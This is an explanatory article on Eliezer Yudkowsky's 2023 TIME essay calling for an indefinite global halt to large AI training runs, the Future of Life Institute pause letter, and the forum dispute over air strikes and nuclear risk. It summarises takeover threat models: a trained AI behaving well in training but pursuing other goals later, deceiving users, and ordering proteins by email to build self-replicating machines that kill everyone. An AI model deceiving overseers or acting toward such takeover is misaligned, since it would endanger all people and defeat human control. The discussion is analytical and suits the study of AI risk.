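# Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay "Shut It All Down" and the 2025 argument over how to warn about AI

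## Background: AI extinction warnings before the essay

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an opinion piece by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had warned for two decades that advanced artificial intelligence was likely to kill everyone. Under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", he asked governments for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest models require big clusters of specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). The essay followed years of research that Yudkowsky judged a failure, but in the few weeks before it appeared, people outside his circle had begun to listen, which surprised him.

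### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky attended neither high school nor college. A TIME (2023) profile, published some months after the essay, counts him among the founders of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the nonprofit's mission was to develop formal tools for designing and analysing general-purpose AI, and by July 2022 it had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. MIRI's *Team* page lists Yudkowsky as co-founder, Nate Soares as president and Malo Bourgon as chief executive.

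In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well, where he published much of his writing on AI. Its readership overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and came to treat AI as one of the most serious risks to humanity. Many of the people who later argued over the essay had been reading him for years, and they argued on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

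MIRI's research was largely theoretical. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that designers should aim an AI at what people would want if their knowledge and morality were ideal. Later he, Soares and others worked on how to specify software agents that fall back on safe behaviour even when their designers get the goals wrong. By December 2020 Soares was reporting that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

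### Why he expects extinction

Yudkowsky gave lay listeners a version of his argument on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, in the episode *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). He defined a superintelligence there as a system that beats any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task.

The argument begins with how engineers train a modern AI. They adjust the numbers in a very large neural network step by step until its output scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the finished system will pursue. Optimising hard for one thing does not reliably produce a mind that wants that thing. Natural selection optimised humans for spreading their genes, for example, but humans invented condoms once their surroundings changed. A system that behaves well in training may therefore pursue something else when it becomes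 capable enough to act in conditions its training never covered. For nearly any such goal, the system could make better use of the atoms in people and their farms than keeping people alive, so it would have a reason to kill us without hating us. According to the argument, it would also succeed. We can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human player even though we cannot predict its moves, and the same would be true of such a system. Researchers could not learn by trial and error, as in other sciences, because the first serious failure would kill everyone.

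Much of this rests on the comparison with evolution, which shows that a trained mind need not want what its trainers rewarded. Concluding that it "almost certainly will not" requires further argument, and other specialists disagree with him on this step. Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that his view was not the consensus. He named Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as the person who disagreed with him from a coherent technical position, and the economist Robin Hanson as an old opponent who still thought he had won their debate.

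A listener asked why a superintelligence could not leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky granted that it would have to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he said that making a system care a tiny bit is as hard as making it care fully, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 one day a year still needs someone to write all of Windows 11. His argument assumes that a system acquires human concerns whole or not at all. Anyone who thinks that training on human writing gives a system a rough, partial copy of those concerns has little reason to accept his argument.

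He was much less definite about timing. He said that ChatGPT itself posed no danger of this kind. Asked how long humanity had, he answered that it might be three years or fifteen, but that he did not expect it to be fifty unless some civilisational catastrophe slowed things down.

In the field, p(doom) is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad. TIME put Yudkowsky's at 99 percent. A colleague at MIRI wrote in 2022 that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower figure than Yudkowsky's. Many of those who objected to the essay were also afraid of AI and differed from him mainly in how sure they were.

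### From research to public warning

Yudkowsky had seen powerful people take up the subject before, and the result had not encouraged him. He told Bankless he had hoped that a conference on AI disaster, which Elon Musk attended, might be the moment when the powerful noticed. In his telling, it led instead to OpenAI, which Musk co-founded in 2015 and which later built ChatGPT. Yudkowsky thought this was close to the worst possible response, because spreading a technology widely does nothing for safety if nobody knows how to make it safe. His explanation that Musk chose openness because friends were calling him a Luddite is a guess at another man's motives. Still, the episode gave him a concrete example of a warning that made matters worse.

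On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a long LessWrong post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people working on the problem should stop aiming at survival and try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that humanity survives, so doubling the odds adds one bit. Raising the probability of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent therefore adds about one bit, while raising it from 50 to 50.1 percent adds less than a hundredth of a bit. He chose this measure to reward work that looks pointless on an ordinary scale. It also explains the post's remark about doubling humanity's chances "from 0% to 0%", in which the zeros are rounded. Doubling a true zero would achieve nothing, and he said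 on Bankless that he would not go on fighting if he had literally no hope.

Part of the post was about how to talk about the danger. Yudkowsky rejected running through the streets wailing about doom, because it would associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves and so weaken everyone's position if an unexpected hope appeared. He also rejected comforting lies, since nobody could then trust the people who had told them. He answered the worry that plain talk might drive some readers to desperate acts by saying that he had tried for a while to follow a rule of not panicking people, that it had worked no better than his other attempts, and that he would now speak plainly.

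It was unclear from the start how literally to take the post. TIME treated it as a real change of mission at MIRI. But according to a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, the title was a joke, as was the closing answer, in which Yudkowsky pretends that the rest was an April Fool's prank, while the pessimism was sincere. The post drew more than 540 comments. One LessWrong writer replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, granting for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed but objecting that the framing was depressing and demotivating, and so a poor way to raise the odds of survival. Another commenter reported the opposite effect, saying that the post, together with a report on a failed alignment strategy, had finally persuaded them to work on the problem. These are only two readers, but the essay set off the same disagreement a year later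 among a far larger audience.

Yudkowsky then published a fuller statement of his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, where he complained that he had several times failed to organise them well and was settling for "a poorly organized list of individual rants". He was writing for people who already followed the subject. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, credits developments such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss in public without others dismissing them as absurd. He writes that policymakers, among others, were now talking about extinction from AI, and doing so better than before. In 2023, MIRI moved its own emphasis from research towards policy and communication.

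The Bankless interview appeared on 20 February 2023. Its hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, had planned to end on cryptocurrency and the metaverse but dropped that part because, Hoffman said in the introduction, nothing else mattered any more. Adams told listeners that he had come away shaken and compared Yudkowsky to a doctor giving a terminal diagnosis. Yudkowsky was on a sabbatical, burned out by his own account. He described a scenario in which an AI emails instructions to laboratories that make proteins to order and a paid helper mixes what arrives in the post, producing microscopic machines that multiply in the open air until "everybody on earth falls over dead in the same second". He added that a smarter system might think of a better method.

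In the interview, five weeks before the essay, Yudkowsky was asked what he would do with godlike control over AI research for the 2020s. He said he would shut down all the large GPU clusters and put the best researchers on an island to work on alignment. He wondered how the world could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a cluster. At the time, he raised this to show how far away a solution was. He said that anyone hoping for a political answer had not understood the technical problem, and that if there was any hope, it lay in some technical idea. He also thought the interview would probably do more harm than good, by sending people into the field with clever schemes that would not work.

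The hosts' reaction changed Yudkowsky's mind about audiences. He told TIME he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void, and people listened instead", so he "doubled down". He went on more podcasts, including one with the Republican congressman Dan Crenshaw. In a TED talk later in 2023, he said he had more or less founded the field of alignment and, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, considered himself "to have failed".

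### March 2023: GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model available to the public, on 14 March 2023. The best-known response came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, the institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to the pause quickly.

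Extinction was only one of the institute's concerns. Its letter also warned of propaganda, the automation of jobs and loss of control over civilisation. The institute wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing systems could continue. It also proposed new regulators, liability for harm done by AI, and tracking of large pools of computing power. It cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, which gives organisms new and sometimes more dangerous abilities, as precedents for restraint.

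The Future of Life Institute's open letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in, so that a pause would apply above some threshold. The institute's staff conceded that the reforms they wanted would take longer than six months, but said the pause could help to channel the political will for them. They answered the objection that rivals abroad would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. Staff had written the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and with the heads of several organisations concerned with AI.

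Somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added false names to the list. The real signatories included prominent people in AI. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on 29 March that Bengio had signed, along with two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

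Critics with little in common responded the same day. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He said AI was already helping people in education, health care and food, and that only governments could enforce a halt, which would mean officials stopping a technology they did not understand. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter fed the hype about AI. For Bender, the harms were concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the environment. Narayanan expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. Neither wanted AI left alone, but they objected that a warning about overpowering machines can advertise them, an objection that would apply even more to anyone who gave a stronger warning.

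Yudkowsky's essay appeared on the day of Kahn's report, and in it he argued that the letter asked for far too little.

People who shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI have disagreed ever since his essay about whether such blunt, confident warnings help or hurt their cause. They argued about this in spring 2023 and again in autumn 2025, when he and Soares made the same demand in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

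## What the essay argued and what it asked governments to do

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) begins by explaining why Yudkowsky did not sign the open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. He wrote that the moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed, but he thought the letter understated how serious the situation was and asked for too little to solve it. The Future of Life Institute lists Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, among the signatories.

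He also thought the letter focused on the wrong point. The institute had warned about AI that was becoming "human-competitive" at general tasks, while Yudkowsky worried about what happens after an AI becomes smarter than humans. He wrote that the important thresholds may not be obvious, and that a laboratory could cross a critical line without noticing. If he is right, regulators cannot rely on stopping laboratories just before their work becomes dangerous, because nobody would know when that was.

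### Why he expected everyone to die

Yudkowsky's central claim was that building a superhumanly smart AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He called this the obvious outcome and said that many researchers who knew the subject well expected it too.

Yudkowsky linked the phrase "many researchers" to a survey by a colleague at MIRI. For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean about 40 percent. The other asked about the same loss as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median was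 20 percent and the mean about 30 percent.

These figures support Yudkowsky's sentence only in part. At least nine of the 44 respondents gave more than 50 percent when asked about AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted, and one of them gave 96 percent, so a fair number of specialists expected disaster, though the typical respondent did not. The question was also broader than extinction. One respondent noted that it could cover a great future that might have been better still. On the other hand, Yudkowsky was talking about what happens if somebody builds a superhuman AI. Bensinger did not ask people to assume that, and their answers would probably have been somewhat higher if he had. He advised caution about drawing strong conclusions, because people's views may have affected whether they replied and because respondents attached many caveats.

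Yudkowsky wrote that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, but that it would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He thought it would probably also take a different kind of AI, since today's systems consist of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Otherwise he expected an AI that would not do what we want, would not care about us or any other sentient life, and would have other uses for our atoms. Engineers might one day be able to make an AI care, he wrote, but nobody yet knew how.

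He then argued that humanity would lose, comparing it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and *Australopithecus* fighting *Homo sapiens*. He asked readers to picture an entire alien civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed, rather than a bookish machine that sends malicious emails. The AI would start out confined to computers, but he did not expect it to stay there because, as he had said on Bankless, it could order proteins from laboratories by email. He expected all biological life to die, not just humans.

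The comparisons make it plausible that a far more capable opponent would beat us, but they do not show that the AI would be an opponent. Yudkowsky relied on his claim that nobody knows how to make an AI care to establish that, and he gave TIME's readers little reason to believe it. He had supported the claim on Bankless with the comparison to natural selection, but he left that out of the essay. He therefore did not address the suspicion that an AI trained on human writing might pick up some concern for humans.

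Yudkowsky doubted that anyone was about to solve the problem. He wrote that OpenAI intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and that just hearing this should make any sensible person panic. He said that DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had no plan at all. His summary of OpenAI's plan was harsh but recognisable. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI set itself the goal of building "a sufficiently aligned AI system that can help us solve all other alignment problems". It planned to try to align highly capable systems and learn what works and what doesn't. That is sensible if people survive the mistakes, but Yudkowsky thought they would not.

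In an aside, Yudkowsky wrote that the danger does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. But he added that nobody knows how to tell whether they are, so people may at some point create minds that ought to have rights and that nobody should own. He thought the AI systems of the time were probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from their training data. If GPT-5 was as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3, though, he thought nobody could justifiably call it even "probably not" self-aware. He also saw this as a safety argument, because people who cannot tell whether they are making a self-aware being do not know what they are doing and should stop.

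### One try, and decades of work

Yudkowsky based his estimate of how long AI safety might take on the more than sixty years between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. He wrote that solving safety for superhuman intelligence "could very reasonably take at least half that long", or thirty years or more. By safety he meant only that the system would not kill literally everyone. The estimate is rough, and he didn't explain why safety research should take about as long as the research that made AI capable. But even a tenth of his estimate would be three years, longer than the six-month pause the open letter asked for.

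Yudkowsky argued that more time would not solve the whole problem because, as he had said on Bankless, nobody would survive a first failure to learn from it. He wrote that getting anything right on the "first really critical try" is an extraordinary thing to ask in science or engineering, and that the AI field was not taking anything like the approach this would require. He added that if we held AI research even to the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, the entire field would be shut down tomorrow.

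OpenAI's researchers and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much engineers can learn from weaker systems. If a chatbot deceives its users for the same reasons that a superhuman AI would, laboratories could practise on chatbots and make many mistakes before the attempt that matters. But if a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise, this practice could teach them the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky stated in the essay, without giving evidence, that the critical attempt to build a superhuman AI is different from the earlier ones, and then discussed what would follow if it is.

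He also thought the industry's leaders were not taking the matter seriously. His example was Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, who had said in February that the company's new Bing search engine would make Google "come out and show that they can dance". Yudkowsky wrote that a chief executive would not talk like this in a sane world. He thought people should have started taking the problem seriously thirty years earlier, and that six months would not make up for the delay.

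### Why he was so blunt

According to Yudkowsky, many of the people building these systems also believed they were heading for catastrophe, and more of them admitted it in private than in public. He said they kept working because each thought the others would go on without them. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all stopped but nobody gains by stopping alone. Yudkowsky wanted the rest of humanity to step in and solve it for the industry. The Future of Life Institute's staff had a similar view of the companies, which they believed would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on.

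Friends had recently told Yudkowsky that when people outside the AI industry first learned about the risk of extinction, they tended to answer, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at almost any mental task.) He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope", because it was saner than any response he had got from the industry in twenty years. He thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was, and should not be told that a six-month moratorium would fix it.

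Yudkowsky knew this was thin evidence. In an interview the day after the essay appeared, he said he had long assumed a halt to AI had no popular support, but his friends kept telling him otherwise and he might have been wrong. He said that he had no clever scheme behind the essay, and that it seemed foolish not even to try to say what ought to be done. He still thought governments were very unlikely to do it and that everyone was going to die.

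When the interviewer suggested waiting for a more dangerous model before raising the alarm, Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-4 was not dangerous in this way, but he did not know what GPT-5 would be able to do. He worried that companies would meanwhile build systems like GPT-4 into everything, which would make a halt politically and technically harder.

Just before listing his demands, Yudkowsky quoted an email that his partner had sent him on 16 March, two days after the release of GPT-4. A little girl called Nina had lost a tooth, and on the same day his partner had seen how well GPT-4 did on standardised tests. She wrote that it was "all going too fast". She worried that telling him would deepen his grief, but she preferred that to each of them suffering alone. Yudkowsky commented that when insiders are grieving because they do not expect a daughter to grow up, it is too late for "playing political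 chess about a six-month moratorium".

Yudkowsky returned to Nina right after the demands. If governments adopted them, he wrote, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened and that maybe Nina would live. He then argued that policymakers would agree to anything so large only if they understood that their own children would die too. By telling the story, he gave readers one child to think about instead of eight billion people, and he asked officials to respond as parents. The story shows that he and his partner were sincere, but it is not evidence that they were right, and he did not offer it as proof. He used it to explain why he would not ask for something smaller that politicians might accept more easily.

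### The demands

Yudkowsky first asked for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States began it, he wrote, China would need to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a technology that would kill people in both countries, not seeking an advantage. An exemption for the American military would make that motive hard to believe.

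If he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might make one exception, for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers would have to keep internet text out of the training and stop before the systems began to talk or plan. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated matters even slightly. He did not explain in the essay why he singled out biology, but in the interview the next day he connected it with human intelligence enhancement. He did not think researchers would solve alignment in a few years. He hoped instead that biologists might find ways to make people smarter, which seemed to him more likely to go well than building a very smart AI.

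The other measures were meant to make the halt work:

- Governments would shut down all the large GPU clusters and all the large training runs.
- They would set a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower it over the coming years.
- They would immediately make multinational agreements to stop the banned work from moving to other countries.
- They would track every GPU sold.
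- They would be prepared to use force against a cluster in a country outside the agreement.

The ceiling has to fall because training algorithms keep improving. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, a developer who stays under a fixed limit can train a model that would once have needed twice that limit. Yudkowsky said in the interview that capping computation would slow progress without stopping it. He also said that a government that waits until models are more powerful has less room before better algorithms make them dangerous.

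Yudkowsky did not define a "large" training run or cluster, and he gave no figure for the ceiling on computing power or for how fast it should fall. He named no body to inspect data centers, and he did not say how the United States might persuade China to join. He also set no condition for ending the moratorium. He could hardly have drafted a treaty in a short magazine piece, but a government that agreed with him would still have had to work out most of the policy.

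### The two disputed sentences

Most of the controversy has been about two sentences in consecutive paragraphs. The first ends the paragraph on GPU clusters, the ceiling on computing power, international agreements and chip tracking. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence reports indicate that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a "shooting conflict between nations" less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". An airstrike is the last resort in a system that otherwise relies on agreements and on knowing where the chips are.

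In the next paragraph, on diplomacy, Yudkowsky asked governments to frame nothing as a conflict between national interests and to make clear that anyone who talks of arms races is a fool. He wrote that humanity lives or dies together in this, which is "not a policy but a fact of nature". He then asked governments to state openly that they considered preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He added that allied nuclear countries should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was needed to reduce the risk from large training runs.

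Yudkowsky addressed both sentences to governments. He did not call on private people to attack data centers, companies or researchers anywhere in the essay. He asked nuclear states to accept a greater chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons, but he did not ask any state to use them. The main dispute about the essay became what this request commits a government to and whether it is defensible.

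### Compared with the six-month letter

| | Future of Life Institute's letter | Yudkowsky's essay |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and all large GPU clusters |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely |
| Who acts | AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | Governments, through multinational agreements |
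| Computing power | Oversight and tracking of large pools of it | A falling ceiling for everyone; tracking of all GPUs sold |
| What may continue | Other AI research, including work to make existing systems safer | Possibly AI for biology alone |
| Countries that refuse | No measures | Force if necessary, including air strikes |
| Purpose of the halt | To write shared safety protocols that outside experts audit | To prevent extinction while safety work that may take decades goes on |

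The two proposals differ in severity largely because they differ in length. The institute's staff could say that six months was too short for rivals to catch up, so they did not need an answer for a country that refused to take part. Under a halt that lasts for decades, such a country would have time to build what everyone else had given up. Yudkowsky therefore needed some way to stop it, and anyone who accepts his timetable but rejects air strikes has to propose a different way.

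The two documents also described very different futures. The Future of Life Institute promised a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems while society adapted. Yudkowsky mentioned no benefits from AI in the meantime. He hoped only that people would stay alive, and he ended with the words "Shut it down."

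## The dispute over air strikes and nuclear risk

Within a day, readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky was asking governments to do. Some took the essay as a call for violence. His defenders thought he had only described how states enforce a treaty. Other readers, including some who shared his fear of AI, thought he wanted governments to attack countries that had never signed one.

### Three readings of the essay

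The text gives least support to the first reading. Yudkowsky addressed the sentence about bombing a rogue data center to governments and named no target. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (jacquesthibs, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced extracts from the essay under the essay's own title, and much of the argument about enforcement took place in its comments. One commenter, Daniel_Eth, pointed out that Yudkowsky wanted governments to adopt a policy under which they might strike, and was not calling for any particular strike now.

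Some journalists went further than calling the essay violent. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* has some basis for its headline, since Yudkowsky did want diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But the headline leaves out his reason, that he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Vice's writer also contrasted the "hypothetical possibility" that AI will kill people with the "likelihood" that Yudkowsky's policy would cause a nuclear war, though both were guesses about things that did not yet exist.

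Defenders preferred the second reading. A commenter called RedStateBlueState thought people were reading far too much into the passage, because Yudkowsky "was just talking about the enforcement mechanism for a treaty" and treaties sometimes rest on force. Another commenter, dsj, replied that most do not, and that states usually comply because they fear economic sanctions or expect the other parties to stop complying if they do.

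A larger problem for this reading is that the strike sentence is about "a country outside the agreement". David Mathers, another commenter, quoted it and concluded, "That is not a treaty enforcement mechanism." A state cannot break a treaty it never signed. Greg Colbourn tried to soften the sentence by taking "rogue datacenter" to mean one run by terrorists or some other private group. Jason, another forum user, answered that such a group would still be inside some country's borders, so bombing it would violate that country's territory. He also doubted that anyone could gather the money and expertise to build AGI unless the host government let them. Yudkowsky's wording supports Jason, because the strike sentence describes a country building the cluster.

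The third reading therefore fits best. Yudkowsky was proposing that an alliance threaten force against states that had not joined it, including nuclear-armed ones. He confirmed this two days after the essay appeared.

### Lawful and unlawful force

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, and a copy of the TIME essay on the Effective Altruism Forum includes both answers as addenda. In the first, he said he had mentioned air strikes because George Orwell and the science-fiction novelist Robert Heinlein had taught him to acknowledge that politics rests on force. Orwell thought totalitarians described mass graves in vague euphemisms so that brutal policies could win support without anybody having to justify the harm. Heinlein thought unarmed citizens should not feel morally superior to the police officers and soldiers who carried guns to protect them.

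By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky wrote, anyone who calls for a law accepts that people who defy it will go to jail, and that guards will shoot them if they try to escape. Anyone who wants an effective treaty may have to accept sanctions that starve families, or a war. He said he had been frank about this harm so that honest opponents could argue that his treaty was not worth it, and he invited them to do so.

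Yudkowsky also said that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. He thought Orwell would have cared more about how many people actually died, and granted that Orwell had a point. This makes his position harder to defend than that of many of his supporters, who stressed that a threat is meant to make an air strike unnecessary. By Yudkowsky's standard, a government that makes the threat must also be able to justify the strike.

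He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. People who say they do not endorse violence, he wrote, do not usually mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. He granted that this distinction does not settle right and wrong, and that someone could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who took up arms against American slavery, but he thought the distinction still mattered. His example was the local rules that let residents block new building. He opposed these rules and thought it important to admit that force ultimately backs them. He also thought it would be wrong to shoot a city councillor who enforced them, and a misuse of language for the shooter to say that the councillor had been violent. He warned that calling a proposal for a treaty "violence" might even encourage real terrorism.

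Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made a similar argument about ordinary usage. He wrote that people use "a call for violence" to mean a call for unlawful acts that no state has sanctioned, for starting a war, or for some specific and imminent violent act. Everyone except a complete pacifist accepts that governments will use armed force to collect taxes and stop robbers. A government is willing to shoot bank robbers to deter bank robbery, and in his view an alliance would be willing to bomb a data center to deter anyone from building one. He also feared that if people call every law violent, they lose the words to condemn an individual who attacks a laboratory.

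Under Mowshowitz's definition, Yudkowsky did not incite individuals. The definition is a weaker defense where other states are concerned, because Mowshowitz's own list includes "starting a war," and the government of a country that had signed nothing would probably regard an air strike on its territory as starting one. Yudkowsky recommended a strike only under a condition, which is a real difference, but the condition is about what the other country builds, regardless of any promise it made.

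The comparison with domestic law also has a gap. A citizen who never agreed to a law must still obey it, because the country has a recognised way of making laws. Devin Kalish, who was broadly sympathetic to the essay, asked what the equivalent would be between countries. He wondered how many states would have to sign, how much of the world's population they would need to represent, and which body would give them their authority. If NATO adopted the treaty, he asked, would it have any more right to threaten China than a mafia has to send threatening letters to AI developers? And if China joined NATO in the agreement, could they threaten Russia together? Kalish thought at least one of these threats would probably be illegitimate, and he wished Yudkowsky had said where the line was. He added that nearly everyone distinguishes state force from private violence without knowing how to apply the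 distinction between states. But Yudkowsky relied on the distinction more than most people do, so he had more need of an answer.

### No first use, and red lines announced in advance

In his second answer, on 31 March, Yudkowsky responded to the claim that he had proposed nuclear strikes. He pointed out that he had written only of running some risk of a nuclear exchange, and added that he meant an exchange started by the other side. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, the allies should be willing to destroy it first, even if that country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in response. He still thought the taboo on using nuclear weapons first made sense, and saw no reason to give it up in order to add "first use of GPU farms" to the list of forbidden things.

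The essay supports him on this point, but some readers had misunderstood it without being influenced by hostile journalists. In the sentence about nuclear risk, Yudkowsky did not say what action would create the risk or who would fire first, so readers had to connect it with the air strike in the previous paragraph.

Yudkowsky also explained why governments should say all this publicly. He asked readers to suppose that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs might wipe out humanity, and that Russia was building a large GPU cluster. The three allies would want to stop Russia even if they knew it would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He argued that the danger would be greatest if Russia expected them to back down. Russia would keep building, the allies would bomb the cluster, and a nuclear war that neither side wanted would follow. If the allies announced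 their red line well in advance, Russia would know not to cross it. Yudkowsky noted that this would hold even if the allies were wrong about AI, because the risk of war depends on how they would act on their beliefs.

He supported the argument by saying that both world wars had started because countries were unclear about what would make them fight. He gave no evidence for this sweeping account of two complicated wars. The argument about Russia depends instead on whether the allies really would carry out the strike. If they would, an announcement makes war less likely, but if they would not, Russia might call their bluff.

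The example also goes further than the essay, in which Yudkowsky asked nuclear states to run "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. The allies in the example would go ahead even if retaliation was certain. This follows from his view that extinction is worse than nuclear war, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors and he expected a superhuman AI to leave none. Critics were therefore right that he would accept a nuclear war to stop AI, but wrong if they said he wanted anyone to start one.

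Yudkowsky also agreed with critics that most international agreements, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, bind only the countries that sign them. He wrote that an alliance that declares it will strike a non-signatory is "extraordinary", but he thought it was necessary because a plan that needed every country to join voluntarily would be impossible. He called it a last resort, after twenty years of trying to create other options.

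### Looking for precedents

Yudkowsky offered one precedent, Israel's 1981 air strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor. Without it, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. A forum commenter, JWS, had suggested the same case and added Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected secret nuclear site in Syria. Israel destroyed both sites without a treaty authorizing the strikes, and JWS noted that threats and proxy conflict followed rather than open war. But JWS claimed no expertise and warned that historians still argue about the consequences of the 1981 strike. If they do, Yudkowsky's claim about Kuwait is weaker evidence than he made it sound.

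Jason replied that neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia, which was then fighting in Ukraine. JWS had already accepted that "all bets are off" with a nuclear-armed state. China had a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but JWS thought it might drop that policy once under attack, or answer an ordinary air strike by disrupting trade, launching mass cyberattacks or invading Taiwan. The two Israeli strikes support the part of Yudkowsky's plan that deals with weaker countries. They are little help in judging the nuclear-risk sentence, which matters only when the other country can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

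Daniel_Eth looked to the Biological Weapons Convention for a precedent instead. He asked whether its members would not be expected to retaliate, possibly with military force, if a country refused to join and then flagrantly did what the convention forbids. He thought that the people who pushed for the convention would have accepted such a response. This makes punishing outsiders seem less strange, but he was supposing what those people would have expected, and he named no case in which members had retaliated.

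Two further comparisons concern the willingness to risk nuclear war. RobertM, a commenter who defended the essay, argued that Western countries may have slightly increased that risk by helping Ukraine, and that most people think this was worth it. Another commenter, justsaying, rejected the comparison, writing that repeatedly bombing China over a central goal of its government would not be a similarly small increase in risk. Kalish pointed to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. If Russia invaded one member, letting it keep that country might be less bad than a global nuclear war, but the members promise to fight because the promise protects all of them.

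Kalish also noted that states have made agreements that knowingly risk nuclear war, such as NATO's Article 5, and agreements to punish countries that develop forbidden weapons, but have hardly ever combined the two. Yudkowsky wanted to combine them, and wanted a stricter international order than any that has existed. Kalish was unsure whether this made the plan unacceptable. A state could reasonably treat human survival as the one purpose that justifies it, but only if it was convinced that human survival was at stake.

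### Four objections to nuclear brinksmanship

Another Effective Altruism Forum user, titotal (2023), published the most detailed criticism of the proposal on 30 March, in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*. (X-risk is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its future.) Yudkowsky clarified his remarks about nuclear weapons the next day, but titotal had already correctly read the proposal as a threat to bomb data centers in nuclear-armed countries. Titotal did not condemn Yudkowsky for it and thought the proposal might make sense for someone whose p(doom) was near 100 percent, but wrote the post for the majority of forum readers, whose estimates were much lower.

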